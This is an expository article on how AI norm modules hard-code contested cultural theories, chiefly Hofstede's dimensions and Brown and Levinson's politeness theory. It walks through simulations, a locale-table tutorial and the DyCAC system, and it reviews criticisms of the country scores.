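# Building Contested Social Science Theories into AI Norm Modules as Fixed Rules

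## What a norm module is and which theories are built into one

A norm module is the part of an AI system that decides which social rules apply in a situation and limits or shapes the system's behaviour accordingly. Developers add one when a system serves people in many countries, because a sentence that seems helpful in one office can seem rude in another. Some developers take the rules from published social science, often from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores for national cultures or Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness. Scholars have argued over both for decades.

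### What goes in and what comes out

Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Compass*, define a norm as a rule or expectation of behaviour that the members of a social group share. They add that the word can also mean what people in the group do on average. A machine needs a more operational definition. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), norms are rules that determine which actions an agent may, must or must not take in a given situation, while values rank outcomes as better or worse.

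A norm module needs a description of the situation (who is addressing whom, about what, and how urgent it is) and facts or guesses about the user, such as country, language and position at work. The module selects the rules that fit and marks the actions open to the system as permitted, required, prohibited or preferred. In *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (2024), an agent that runs on a language model first acquires norms, then identifies which one applies now, then picks an action that conforms to it.

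The software can be simple. In *Embracing AWKWARD! Real-time Adjustment of Reactive Plans Using Social Norms* (2022), each norm is a short text record with a name, a behaviour and a "deontic operator", which marks the behaviour as obligatory, allowed or forbidden. The module compares the agent's behaviour with the norm and reorders the agent's priorities while the program runs.

An assistant that an American company built to check business documents might receive a report from a user who writes in English and whose account lists Japan as its region. The report goes to a client the next morning, and the assistant finds that the cost total leaves out a whole quarter. It has to tell the user. It could write, "The total on page 4 is wrong, because it omits the fourth quarter." It could thank the user, apologise for raising a point so late and suggest another look at the total. Or it could just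 ask which quarters the total covers. A norm module might classify disclosing the error as required, blaming the user as prohibited and softened wording as preferred. The preference can conflict with the requirement, because the user may miss the error if the wording is too soft.

A runtime constraint is a rule that a system applies while it is in use, as opposed to something it learned in training. Hard-coding a theory means fixing its categories, numbers or formulas in a system so that evidence from use cannot change them. The two often occur together, but not always. For example, "Soften criticism for users in Japan" is a runtime constraint, but it is hard-coded only if it still applies after the user has written "please just tell me what is wrong".

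A norm module doesn't need a theory of culture. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) gave that name to a component that learns norms from other agents' behavior. The agents play a fruit-harvesting game in which several institutions announce rules, and the module infers which institution the group obeys from how the other players act. A module built on Hofstede or on Brown and Levinson instead starts with the important distinctions already drawn.

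### Hofstede's six dimensions

Between 1967 and 1973 IBM surveyed the staff of its subsidiaries around the world about their values. Hofstede, who had founded the personnel research department of IBM Europe, analysed the answers. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, a site of the Spanish bank BBVA, he recalls having more than 100,000 questionnaires from 40 countries and struggling for a long time to find patterns among individuals. The data made much more sense once he compared the mean answers of countries. From those means he derived national culture dimensions, scales on which whole countries have a position. There are now six:

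- Power distance is the extent to which the less powerful members of a society accept and expect that power is unequal.
- Uncertainty avoidance is the degree of unease in a society about an unknown or ambiguous future.
- Individualism, as opposed to collectivism, is the looseness of people's ties to groups beyond their immediate family.
- Masculinity, as opposed to femininity, is the weight a society gives to achievement and assertiveness over cooperation and care, and it goes with a sharper division of emotional roles between men and women.
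- Long-term orientation is a focus of effort on the future, where its opposite is a focus on the present and the past.
- Indulgence, as opposed to restraint, is the freedom a society gives people to satisfy their desires for enjoying life.

Only the first four come from the IBM data. Long-term orientation came from a later survey of students in 23 countries, and indulgence from an analysis of the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey. A country's score is its position on one dimension, calculated from the average answers of a sample. Most published scores lie between 0 and 100. On power distance, Austria scores 11, the United States 40 and Guatemala 95.

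In the case of the faulty report, a module of this kind would look up Japan's scores before the assistant started writing. A high enough power distance score could trigger formal address and a ban on flat contradiction. The uncertainty avoidance score could set how much detail the assistant gives about the error and its correction, and the individualism score could determine whether it writes "you omitted a quarter" or "the report omits a quarter". The developer supplies these rules, since a country's scores only summarise answers to questions about values.

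### Face and face-threatening acts

Brown and Levinson start from single utterances and the idea of face, the public self-image that people try to keep up in front of others. Positive face is the wish to be approved of, and negative face is the wish not to be imposed on. A face-threatening act is an utterance that goes against the hearer's or the speaker's face. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) built a set of workplace emails around five such acts: a request, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and an expression of thanks. An apology threatens the sender's own face because it admits a fault, and thanks do so because they acknowledge a debt.

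In *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage* (1987), Brown and Levinson argue that people everywhere want to be approved of and not to be imposed on. They call these two wishes "face", and argue that speakers everywhere soften threats to it in similar ways. Speakers show approval and fellow feeling (positive politeness), show reluctance to intrude (negative politeness), or only hint. Cultures differ in how serious they consider a given act and which kind of softening they favour. The theory is attractive to anyone who wants one piece of software to work in every language.

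The assistant's message about the missing quarter is a criticism, so it threatens the user's positive face. It also means an evening of extra work, which threatens the user's negative face. A module built on this theory would estimate how serious the threat is, using a simple sum that Brown and Levinson call the politeness equation, and then choose among the blunt statement, the cushioned one and the hint. Politeness theory applies to a single act between two parties, whereas Hofstede's scores are fixed for a whole country.

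Brown and Levinson's theory was made for interactions between people, so it doesn't specify how much power an AI assistant has over its user, or the user over it. Cheng and colleagues separate norms between humans from norms between a human and an AI system, and they note that people may expect more deference from an AI than from another person. A developer has to decide, without an answer from the theory, whether the assistant should write as a colleague, a junior or a tool.

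### Four uses of a theory

Developers can use a social theory in an AI system as a fixed rule, an adjustable starting guess, a training signal or a standard for tests. People who argue about "using Hofstede in AI" often don't distinguish between these uses, although they carry quite different risks.

The clearest fixed rules are in older simulations. Verwaart (2011), in *Agent-Based Modeling of Culture's Consequences for Trade*, gave simulated traders rules that depend on Hofstede scores. For instance, traders from a collectivist culture favour customers from their own group. *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (2026) adds variation by treating each country's score as a mean, assuming a spread around it and drawing a separate value for each simulated citizen. The rule is still fixed, because nothing a simulated citizen does can change the mean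 or the spread.

A fixed rule can also be written as ordinary prose in a prompt, which fixes the instruction but not the model's behaviour. Tenzer and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.5 translate five emails from an American employee to a Japanese supervisor. The most detailed of their three prompts described Japan as "high-context, high power-distance, and collectivist" ("high-context" is the anthropologist Edward Hall's term for cultures in which people leave much unsaid) and asked for wording that preserves the face of both sides. It thus combined Hofstede's vocabulary with Brown and Levinson's in one runtime constraint. The model replaced first names with surnames and job titles and added self-deprecating phrases, but the directness of the messages changed only slightly and inconsistently, although the prompt had stressed indirectness.

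With an adjustable starting guess, the theory speaks first and the user can correct it. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Box Me In*, describe a system called DyCAC that begins a conversation by picking several countries whose Hofstede profiles seem compatible with the user's first message. At every turn it multiplies two estimates for each country, how probable it is that the user comes from there and how well the latest utterance fits its profile, and it rescales the products so that they add up to one. These weights give an average profile. The system then mixes in a profile it reads directly from the user's own style:

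final profile = (1 − λ) × weighted country average + λ × observed style

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the observed style counts. If the user in Japan answered the cushioned message with "Which number is wrong?", both terms could shift towards plainness. Dai and colleagues compared this mixture with a version that used only the single best-fitting country. On the part of a seven-language emotion-understanding test that includes images, the mixture scored 37.6 and the single-country version 35.0 with one model, and 37.4 and 36.9 with another. These gains are small, and the single-country version apparently also lacked the observed style, so it is unclear which of the two changes helped. DyCAC also keeps some hard-coding, since the six dimensions and each country's six numbers stay fixed while the weights change.

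A theory used as a training signal shapes the material from which a model learns. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, turned Hofstede scores into phrases, such as "highly hierarchical, moderately collective" for Mexico. They used the phrases to instruct a large model to act out conversations between people from each country, then trained smaller models on the conversations that passed a quality filter. The scores' influence is mixed into the smaller models' weights with everything else they learned, so there is no score for a developer to look up or a user to dispute. Further training could change that influence, so the theory is not hard-coded, but it is harder to inspect than a rule.

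*CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) falls between a fixed rule and a training signal. Its model passes text through groups of specialised sub-networks under three hard-coded headings: contextuality, after Hall; interpersonality, after Brown and Levinson; and normativity, after Hofstede and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Training sets the numerical weights that determine what the sub-networks do, but it cannot add a fourth heading or show that one of the three was a mistake.

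Finally, researchers use a theory to score models. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), language models answer the 2013 version of Hofstede's questionnaire, the Values Survey Module, and their distance from a country is the sum of the gaps on each dimension. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) applies the same kind of measure to six countries. Scoring a system doesn't change its behaviour unless a developer then adjusts it to shorten the distance.

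Of the four, only the fixed rule fully hard-codes a theory. If the theory is wrong about the user with the faulty report, a system that treats it as a starting guess can correct the error within a few messages, but one that treats it as a fixed rule will repeat the error with every user it assigns to Japan.

### Why builders choose these theories

Verwaart is unusually open about why the simulation uses Hofstede's theory. Anthropologists' rich descriptions of single cultures would suit a model of one society, but the simulation had to cover many. Among the theories that compare cultures on scales, Hofstede's had five dimensions at the time, compared with 18 in the rival GLOBE project, and Hofstede's scales ran from 1 to 100. The theory also covered matters that others missed, had the most data behind it and was the most widely used. Verwaart's main reason is that the scores predict many facts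 about societies, and Hofstede does list more than 400 significant correlations with data from other sources. Verwaart also mentions that an expert on the model was directly available. Gert Jan Hofstede, Geert Hofstede's son and co-author, was a supervisor of the thesis.

Most of these reasons are good engineering reasons. A table with six numbers for each of some 76 to 93 countries fits in a small file, and a reviewer will recognise the citation. Politeness theory has no table of countries, but it offers a short list of concepts and a formula, and it is claimed to hold for every language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits it with giving researchers a vocabulary for asking whether models detect threats to face and soften them. But convenience and wide use are not evidence that a theory is right about the person a system is talking to. Verwaart wrote that dimensional models "do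 not depict individuals, but average group characteristics", and meant the simulated traders to be typical of a culture. Hofstede gives the same warning and calls applying national scores to individuals a common error, the ecological fallacy.

### What "contested" means

These theories are contested in a stronger sense than merely having critics, as every social science theory does. Specialists dispute their concepts (whether a nation has one culture, whether face is fundamentally an individual's wish), their measurements (whether the questionnaires measure what they are labeled as measuring) or their range (whether findings hold beyond the people and languages studied). Disagreements over small numerical differences would not matter much to a norm module.

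Some of the dispute has reached AI research. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), a study of how polite and rude prompts affect language models, keeps the concept of face and assumes that every speaker, human or machine, has some model of the other's face needs. But it treats a politeness strategy's effect on face as dependent on the language, which gives up much of the universality that makes the theory convenient. *Whose Norms?* (2026) asked people in five countries what they would do themselves and what the norm is. On a simple reading of Hofstede, people in individualist countries should be more willing to let personal preference prevail in their own choices. Brazilians did so in 42 per cent of answers and Americans in 23 per cent, although Brazil's individualism score is 38 and that of the United States is 91. Five countries and one kind of question cannot refute a theory, but a rule that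 predicted preferences from the score would have ranked these two countries in the wrong order.

The theories are contested, but they also have defenders. Shen and colleagues call Hofstede's and Schwartz's work "extensively validated across more than 70 national cultures", and Verwaart writes that Hofstede's framework has survived heavy criticism. A developer who accepts the theories still has to choose what to enter for Japan. Tenzer and colleagues told their model that Japan is collectivist and high in power distance. Liu and colleagues, working from Hofstede scores, described it to theirs as "moderately hierarchical, moderately individualistic". An assistant given the first description has much more reason to apologize at length for the missing quarter than one given the second.

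## How country scores are turned into an agent's behaviour

Japan scores 54 on power distance and 46 on individualism. Both numbers are near the middle of the scale, so a developer can call the country "high in power distance" or "moderately hierarchical" by moving the point where "high" begins. Hofstede's theory doesn't set that point. It ranks countries on each dimension and describes in prose how people near the two ends tend to behave. The developer also has to decide which of the agent's actions a dimension affects, how strongly, and what the agent does when two dimensions favour opposite actions.

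Before large language models, engineers filled these gaps with formulas in simulated traders and virtual characters. Those systems are now mostly of historical interest, but the assumptions in their formulas are easy to see. More recent systems put the cultural rule into a prompt, so much of its effect depends on the language model.

### Traders with a cultural setting

Verwaart worked with Gert Jan Hofstede and the computer scientist Catholijn Jonker to explain why the research game Trust and Tracing produced different results in different countries. Players trade sealed envelopes whose quality only the producer knows. A buyer can trust the seller's claim about the quality or pay to have it checked, but checking an honest seller damages the relationship.

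In the simulated version, each agent judges a possible deal by its utility:

U = w_value × V + w_qual × Q + w_risk × R

V is the economic value of the deal, Q reflects the agent's preference for quality and R its avoidance of risk. The three weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Culture changes the weights, along with other settings such as impatience, the probability that an agent breaks off a negotiation when its partner concedes too little. Every setting has a default, a minimum and a maximum, which the modellers assumed to be the same in all cultures. Cultural factors then move it:

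adjusted setting = default + (maximum − default) × strongest upward factor − (default − minimum) × strongest downward factor

A factor is a country score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, sometimes combined with a fact about the relationship, such as whether the partner belongs to the agent's own group. Impatience, for example, has a default of 0.3, a minimum of 0.1 and a maximum of 0.7. Verwaart describes traders from uncertainty-avoiding cultures as impatient and traders from long-term-oriented cultures as patient. In the model, Japan scores 0.92 on uncertainty avoidance and 0.80 on long-term orientation. If no other factor were stronger, a Japanese agent's impatience would be 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.92 − 0.2 × 0.80, or about 0.51, where 0.4 and 0.2 are the distances from the default to the maximum and the minimum.

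Only the 0.92 and the 0.80 come from Hofstede's data. The modellers took the links between dimensions and settings from the literature and from interviews with experts, and they made each effect proportional to the score "as long as there is no further evidence". Factors that push in the same direction are not added together, so two factors of 0.5 and one of 0.2 have a joint effect of 0.5. The modellers worked through one dimension at a time because they and their expert found the combined effect of several too complex to estimate directly, so the combined effect comes from the formula and not from the expert.

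Some test runs checked whether the program behaved as intended. With one dimension at 0.1 or 0.9 and the rest at 0.5, collectivist agents completed an average of 117 transactions with partners from their own group and 39 with outsiders, while individualist agents completed 66. Verwaart considers such results believable. But the modellers had written a preference for one's own group into the rules, so its reappearance in the output is little evidence of how real traders behave.

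A harder test used four hypotheses drawn from games that people had played in the United States and the Netherlands. The two countries have similar scores except on masculinity, where the Netherlands has 14 and the United States 62. In 310 pairs of runs, the agents with American scores traded higher quality, cheated more and checked more than those with Dutch scores, as the American players had. The fourth hypothesis, that they would also negotiate more quality certificates, did not hold. The modellers had found that the difference in certification costs between buyers and suppliers mattered in the American games, so they added the buyer's tracing fee to the formula for risk and repeated the runs. All four hypotheses then held, with certificates in 48 per cent of high-quality deals for the American agents and 41 per cent for the Dutch.

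This is a sensible way to improve a simulation, but it is weak evidence for the cultural formula, because the repair concerned the economics of the game and the modellers checked the repaired version against the same human games that had exposed the fault. Verwaart writes that one successful match does not guarantee correct predictions for other cultures.

In a sensitivity analysis, the speed at which agents make concessions accounted for about 56 per cent of the variance in the number of transactions when the agents had Iran's scores, but less than 1 per cent when they had Japan's. A bad guess about that setting could therefore seriously distort the results for one country and go unnoticed in another.

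### Characters who value people differently

Around 2010, researchers who built virtual characters for intercultural training used the dimensions to influence which goals a character pursues. Their architecture ran ORIENT, a game in which players meet a fictional people called the Sprytes. A character chooses the goal with the highest utility, and its culture's individualism score sets how much a goal's effects on other characters count towards that utility.

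Suppose a character could give food to a hungry neighbour whom it dislikes. The giver would lose 1 and the neighbour would gain 5. With an individualism score of 0, the gift has a utility of 4 and the character is inclined to make it. At 50 the utility is 1.5, and at 100 it is −1, so the character keeps the food. Another term, scaled by power distance, makes helping someone of higher status more attractive. Hofstede writes that people in collectivist cultures look after one another in exchange for loyalty, but the designers themselves chose how much one character's hunger counts against another's.

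The designers then showed 42 people two videos of a dinner party, with individualism set to 0 in one and 100 in the other. The viewers recognised the intended values, but of those who noticed a difference between the groups, 63 per cent attributed it to the characters' personalities and only 30 per cent to their culture.

A later design, the social importance dynamics model, instead uses cultural scores to raise or lower the social importance each character assigns to everyone it meets. This number represents how far the character is willing to act in that person's interest. In a collectivist culture, for instance, outsiders start with less importance and members of the group with more. Some acts claim importance (asking a favour, joining a table) and others confer it (a greeting, an offer of help). A character considers a claim inappropriate if it exceeds the importance it assigns to the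 person making the claim.

Mc Breen, Di Tosto and colleagues (2011) had laid the groundwork for this in *Linking norms and culture* with "metanorms", which connect Hofstede's dimensions to what counts as appropriate in different relationships. Metanorms improve considerably on a rule such as "be formal in Japan" because the model can represent "How are you?" as welcome from a friend and presumptuous from a stranger without a separate rule for each.

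Turning country scores into an agent's behaviour requires many numbers. One scene in the training program Traveller, in which a lost tourist looks for directions in a beach bar, used 5 rules for assigning importance, 8 claims and 34 acts that confer importance. The designers set the values according to their own reading of the theory and deliberately exaggerated the cultural differences so that learners would notice them.

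The designers tried the scene on 37 Dutch and 35 Portuguese participants. The Netherlands scores 80 on individualism and Portugal 27, but the characters had scores of either 100 or 0. As the designers expected, Portuguese participants had a better opinion of the collectivist characters' behaviour than Dutch participants did. The designers also expected Dutch participants to think more highly of the individualist characters than the Portuguese did, but the Dutch participants did not. Participants from both countries rated the individualist characters as friendlier and more likeable than the collectivist ones. Every participant played a stranger, and collectivist characters are least forthcoming with strangers, so the result may not carry over to other scenes. Even so, a designer who had matched the characters to Portugal's score would have given Portuguese users the collectivist characters,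 which they found less likeable.

### A table with one row per locale

A fixed table is much simpler to build. CallSphere's *Cultural Sensitivity in AI Agents*, a tutorial from a company that sells AI voice agents, recommends Hofstede's dimensions as a practical framework for setting an agent's behaviour. Its table has rows for Japan, Germany, the United States, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, and columns for formality, directness, context style, tolerance of humour, greeting style, depth of apology and prohibited topics. None of these columns is a Hofstede dimension, and the table contains no country scores. The developer supplied every entry, and the theory serves mainly as a citation.

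The row for Japan specifies a formal, indirect, high-context style with light humour, an elaborate greeting and extensive apology. It also prohibits "direct criticism" and personal questions about age or salary. The row for Germany specifies a formal, direct and brief style. A short function converts the entries into sentences in the language model's prompt.

Suppose the assistant that has found the missing quarter uses the row for Japan. Its prompt contains instructions to use honorifics, open with a warm greeting, hedge negative feedback, suggest rather than instruct, and avoid all direct criticism. It's hard to tell the user that the cost total is wrong without criticizing, so the assistant might write, "Thank you very much for sharing this careful report. It may be worthwhile to take another look at the total." A user in a hurry could easily mistake that for politeness and send the report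 uncorrected.

The code also has faults. Two of the seven columns, context style and depth of apology, never reach the prompt, so "extensive" apology has no effect. A separate filter splits each prohibited topic into single words and searches the reply for them, even inside longer words. One prohibited topic includes the word "age", so the filter would reject "The total on page 4 is wrong" because "page" contains "age". According to a comment in the code, production systems use machine-learning classifiers instead. A classifier would not mistake "page" for "age", but it would also enforce the ban on direct criticism more reliably.

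CallSphere's written advice is better than its table. The tutorial says that profiles "should be defaults, not assumptions" and that users should always be able to override them. It also discusses a Japanese user who writes informally in English, and recommends adapting to how that person writes. But none of the published functions takes a user's preferences or messages as input, so a developer who copied the code as it stands would have a fixed rule. This is one company's tutorial and doesn't show how common such tables are.

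### From a message to a directive in DyCAC

DyCAC, the system that weights several countries and mixes in the user's own style, needs no row for the user's locale. Dai and colleagues built it from a series of prompts to a language model, without any additional training. At each turn it goes through these steps:

1. The model extracts facts from the dialogue, the speaker's intention and emotion, and cues such as "direct", "formal" or "hedging".
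2. On the first turn, it names a fixed number of countries or regions from which such a speaker might come. On later turns, the system drops countries that no longer fit and asks the model for replacements.
3. For each country, the model itself supplies the two estimates that determine the weight, the speaker's likely origin and the fit of the dialogue, as scores between 0 and 1. The system drops countries whose weights are very low.
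4. The model rates the speaker's style on the six dimensions, staying between 40 and 60 where the evidence is weak, and the system mixes this rating into the weighted average in the proportion λ.
5. Each of the six results becomes "low" if it is below 35, "high" if it is above 65 and "medium" otherwise. A fixed table supplies one written directive for every dimension and level.
6. A planner chooses a tactic for the reply, such as probing, reassuring or conceding, and the model writes it with the directives in view.

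DyCAC multiplies the origin score by the fit score, much as Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a belief by the probability of the evidence if that belief is true. But DyCAC's "prior" already draws on cues from the latest message, and the fit score uses the same message, so the message counts twice. The prompt for the fit score also names the country beside its six numbers from Hofstede's data, so the score can reflect what the model has learned about how Japanese or American people talk, as well as those numbers.

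Some invented numbers show how the steps would work for the faulty report. The user's first message leads to a weight of 0.6 for Japan and 0.4 for the United States. Their power distance scores are 54 and 40, so the weighted average is 48.4, or "medium", and the directive is "Be polite and respectful without sounding stiff." The assistant sends a cushioned message. The user replies, "Which number is wrong?", and the model rates the style of that reply at 20. If the country weights stay the same and λ is 0.5, the blended score falls to 34.2, or "low", and the directive becomes "Speak as an equal; be plain, direct, and collaborative." Changing only λ, to 0.4, gives a score of 37.0 and leaves the old directive in place.

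DyCAC and CallSphere both draw on Hofstede, but they can recommend nearly opposite replies for the same Japanese user. If DyCAC gave all the weight to Japan and the user's style added nothing, power distance and individualism would both be medium, while masculinity (95) and uncertainty avoidance (92) would be high. The directives for those two high scores call for a decisive, outcome-focused manner, less ambiguity and a concrete next step. The assistant might then write, "The total on page 4 leaves out the fourth quarter. Adding it will correct the figure before tomorrow's deadline."

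### What DyCAC gained

Dai and colleagues tested the system on SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two characters with private goals talk to each other. The tests covered 450 combinations of scenario and characters, and the language model GPT-4o scored each conversation on seven criteria. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 3.56 overall on its own, 3.80 with DyCAC, and 3.61 with DyCAC but without the cultural inference.

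Removing culture reduced performance by 0.19 points, removing the perception step by 0.16, and removing the memory by 0.15. The three losses add up to about twice the total gain of 0.24 points, so the parts evidently depend on one another, and none of the losses can be attributed entirely to the part removed.

Compliance with social rules, the criterion closest to a norm module's purpose, hardly changed. On a scale from −10 to 0, it rose from −0.14 to −0.12 with DyCAC, but with a larger model it fell slightly, from −0.21 to −0.23. These scores were already close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement. Most of the gain came from obtaining information and achieving the character's goals, which are useful abilities but not obviously cultural. Another weakness is that the judge is a language model, which may reward the same conventions of polite conversation that other language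 models have learned.

CEDAR, the seven-language test of emotion understanding, avoids that problem because every question has a set answer for each language. On its text-only part, the blended profile scored 41.9 and the single-country profile 41.2 with one model, and 41.8 and 40.8 with another. The first model scored 31.4 without any framework, so nearly all of the improvement was there before the system mixed countries or added the user's style. A rival method, in which two models debate the cultural scenario, reached 41.4. These results suggest that structured reasoning about the situation helps a good deal and that blending helps a little more. Measuring how much Hofstede's numbers contribute would require a control condition with wrong or shuffled scores.

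In 70.4 per cent of the SOTOPIA conversations, the country with the largest weight changed more than twice. This is puzzling if the weights represent a speaker's country of origin, which doesn't change during a conversation. Dai and colleagues regard the changes as shifts in communicative style, and they found a larger improvement in those conversations than in the rest. Their reading is plausible, but it makes a country only a label for a style, and the system already rates style directly in step 4. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that Hofstede's theory describes whole countries or broad regions, so DyCAC captures national differences but misses subcultures. If the user with the faulty report writes bluntly because accountants tend to, the system can only represent this as a resemblance to a blunter country.

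### The choices left to the engineer

The theory supplies the dimensions, the scores and a general description of the two ends of each scale. The rest of each design came from the people who built it:

| Choice | Trading agents | Social importance model | Locale table | DyCAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link from a value to an act | Literature and expert interviews | Designers' reading of the theory | Developer's entries | Eighteen written directives |
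| Size of the effect | Proportional to the score, within a fixed range | A multiplier for each rule | Depends on the language model | Depends on the language model |
| Threshold | None for the scores | Importance that an act claims or confers | Developer's choice of category | 35 and 65 |
| Conflict between dimensions | Strongest upward factor against strongest downward factor | Tests varied only one dimension | Does not arise | Depends on the language model |
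| Influence of the user's own behaviour | None | Inappropriate claims lower the user's importance | None in the published code | The number λ |

Some of these choices matter more than the differences between countries. If DyCAC's threshold for "high" were 50 instead of 65, Japan's score of 54 would count as high power distance, and the directive would be to preserve face and phrase pushes as suggestions. The assistant would go back to softening its message about the missing quarter, without any new information about Japan.

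Simulations that vary individuals within a country, such as *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape*, also need a standard deviation, which sets how widely individuals spread around the country score. Its size determines how much two countries' populations overlap, even when their scores stay the same. Japan scores 14 points higher than the United States on power distance. If individual values in each country followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, a random Japanese citizen would score below a random American about 2 times in 100. With a standard deviation of 20, this would happen about 31 times in 100.

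Engineers have to make some choices like these, because every model of behaviour needs some numbers that its theory doesn't supply. They could estimate more of these numbers from evidence, for example by recording how people in several countries correct a colleague's report. The social importance model's designers named this kind of data-driven approach as one of their most important remaining tasks. But even a carefully estimated effect would still multiply the country score, including any error in it.

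## Whether the country scores measure what the rules assume

If a norm module softens criticism because Japan scores 54 on power distance, its behaviour depends on how people answered a few questions about their jobs. The scores are worth checking, starting with the questions, before anyone builds a rule on them.

### From answers to a score

Hofstede published the Values Survey Module (VSM) so that other researchers could produce country scores. The latest version, Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), asks respondents to imagine an ideal job and rate how important various features of it would be. Other questions ask about their experience and opinions. Each dimension has four questions. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, list the ones for power distance with their weights:

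| Question | Scale | Weight | Answer that raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02. How important is a boss you can respect? | 1 (utmost) to 5 (little or none) | 35 | Important |
| 07. How important is it that your boss consults you about your work? | 1 (utmost) to 5 (little or none) | 35 | Unimportant |
| 20. How often are subordinates afraid to contradict their boss? | 1 (never) to 5 (always) | 25 | Often |
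| 23. Should organisations avoid at all cost giving a subordinate two bosses? | 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree) | 25 | Agree |

A researcher averages the sample's answers to each question, then weights and combines the averages:

power distance = 35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + constant

Here m07 is the average answer to question 07, and so on. The constant shifts every country's score by the same amount. With invented averages of 2.3 for question 07, 1.8 for 02, 3.1 for 20 and 2.6 for 23, the score is 30 before the constant is added. A difference of only 0.4 in the average answer to question 07 would be enough to produce the 14-point gap between Japan and the United States.

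None of the four questions is about how people prefer to be told of a mistake. The closest is question 20, on how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, but a respondent who answers "always" may well think this is bad. A rule that stops an assistant from contradicting users in high-scoring countries treats reported fear as a preference for not being contradicted.

Many of the published scores come from the older IBM survey, which used different questions. Komisarof and Akaliyski (2025), in *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism*, list the questions used for individualism. A country scored as more individualist if its IBM staff cared about personal time, freedom in how they did the job and challenging work. It scored as more collectivist if they cared about training, good physical conditions such as ventilation and lighting, and full use of their skills.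 Ventilation has no obvious connection to loyalty to a group, and Komisarof and Akaliyski report that scholars now largely agree that few of these questions address the central idea of individualism-collectivism. Hofstede himself acknowledged that IBM had not designed its questionnaire to compare national values.

### McSweeney, Baskerville and Hofstede's replies

In 2002 the management scholar Brendan McSweeney criticised Hofstede's model in a paper subtitled "A triumph of faith – a failure of analysis". He objected that the staff of one company cannot represent whole nations, that the model treats each nation as culturally uniform, and that questionnaires don't reveal the values that drive behaviour. Hofstede replied in the same journal with *Dimensions do not exist* (2002).

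Hofstede responded to criticism of the IBM sample by arguing that the survey measured differences between nations, which requires only matched samples. If people in the same occupations at the same company give different answers in Japan and the United States, neither the occupation nor the employer can explain the difference. Hofstede also gave some of the questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries who were taking courses at a Swiss business school. They worked for other organisations and all answered in English, yet the main country differences reappeared, so neither IBM nor the translations had produced them.

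This is a good answer, but people matched by job can still differ in social position. Komisarof and Akaliyski point out that a middle-class employee is close to the average person in France, whereas the middle class in India is roughly the top 5 per cent. Comparing IBM's French and Indian staff therefore mixes the effects of nationality with those of social position.

Hofstede partly conceded the other two objections. He agreed that surveys should not be the only way to study culture and that nations are not the best units, but said they are usually the only ones with comparable data. Beugelsdijk, Kostova and Roth (2017), in *An overview of Hofstede-inspired country-level culture research in international business since 2006*, defend the country as a unit because their field studies what happens when firms cross borders, and they consider Hofstede's framework best suited to the country level.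 A norm module usually addresses one person, so their defence doesn't extend to it.

Hofstede put most weight on outside evidence, which he accused McSweeney of ignoring. The 1980 book reported about 90 significant correlations between the scores and other data, including national income, income inequality and the share of their budgets that rich countries spend on foreign aid. By 2001 the count had passed 400. Random noise would not produce that many. But rich and poor countries differ in many ways, and a score that tracks wealth will correlate with most of them. Beugelsdijk and colleagues endorse an earlier recommendation to separate the effects of culture from other effects of a country. Hofstede himself wrote that the correlations imply nothing about causes.

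In her 2003 article *Hofstede Never Studied Culture*, the accounting scholar Rachel Baskerville made the more basic objection that numerical indices for countries aren't a study of culture. Gerlach and Eriksson cite the article for the criticism that Hofstede's work oversimplifies, ignores differences within nations and assumes that each nation has one static culture. Hofstede's reply, *What is culture?*, appeared the same year. A developer doesn't have to settle whether the scores measure culture, because a score could help predict how people react to criticism even if "culture" is the wrong name for what it measures.

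Hofstede had already accepted such a test in his reply to McSweeney. He used to write "CULTURE DOESN'T EXIST" on the board for new students, and he said the same of values and dimensions. In his view, all three are constructs that have to prove their usefulness by explaining and predicting behaviour, and researchers should drop them when they stop doing so.

McSweeney, Brown and Iliopoulou (2016), in *Claiming Too Much, Delivering Too Little*, applied this test to one of Hofstede's favourite examples. He had written that masculine countries such as Ireland, Britain and the United States fight out their industrial conflicts, while feminine ones such as Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands prefer compromise. Between 1996 and 2000, Denmark lost an average of 296 working days a year per 1,000 employees to labour disputes, and Ireland, the next highest, lost 91. Between 2001 and 2005, Denmark and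 Sweden had the highest figures of the six. Without Denmark, the first period would fit Hofstede's division, but the second still would not. Six countries is a small sample, and strikes also depend on labour law, but Hofstede chose the example himself and repeated it in several books.

### Whether the questions belong together

Adding up answers makes most sense if the questions measure the same thing. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha. For k questions on a common scale, with an average correlation of r between pairs of questions:

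alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Four questions with an average correlation of 0.37 have an alpha of about 0.70, the usual minimum. If the questions are unrelated, alpha is 0. For country scores, the correlations are calculated across countries, so alpha for power distance depends partly on whether people care less about being consulted in countries where they report more fear of contradicting bosses.

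In 1980 Hofstede reported alphas of 0.84 for power distance and 0.77 for individualism. But he had selected the questions after seeing the answers, and Gerlach and Eriksson suspect that this inflated the figures. Later versions of the questionnaire did much worse. *An international study of the psychometric properties of the Hofstede values survey* (Spector, Cooper and colleagues, 2001) tested the 1994 version on samples from 23 nations and provinces. Even with answers averaged by sample, alpha was poor for every dimension except long-term orientation, and the questions did not group into Hofstede's five dimensions. Hofstede replied that the scales had to be reliable because the country scores had proved valid, and that poorly matched samples might explain the poor results. Two of the researchers then controlled for the samples' demographic differences and found no improvement.

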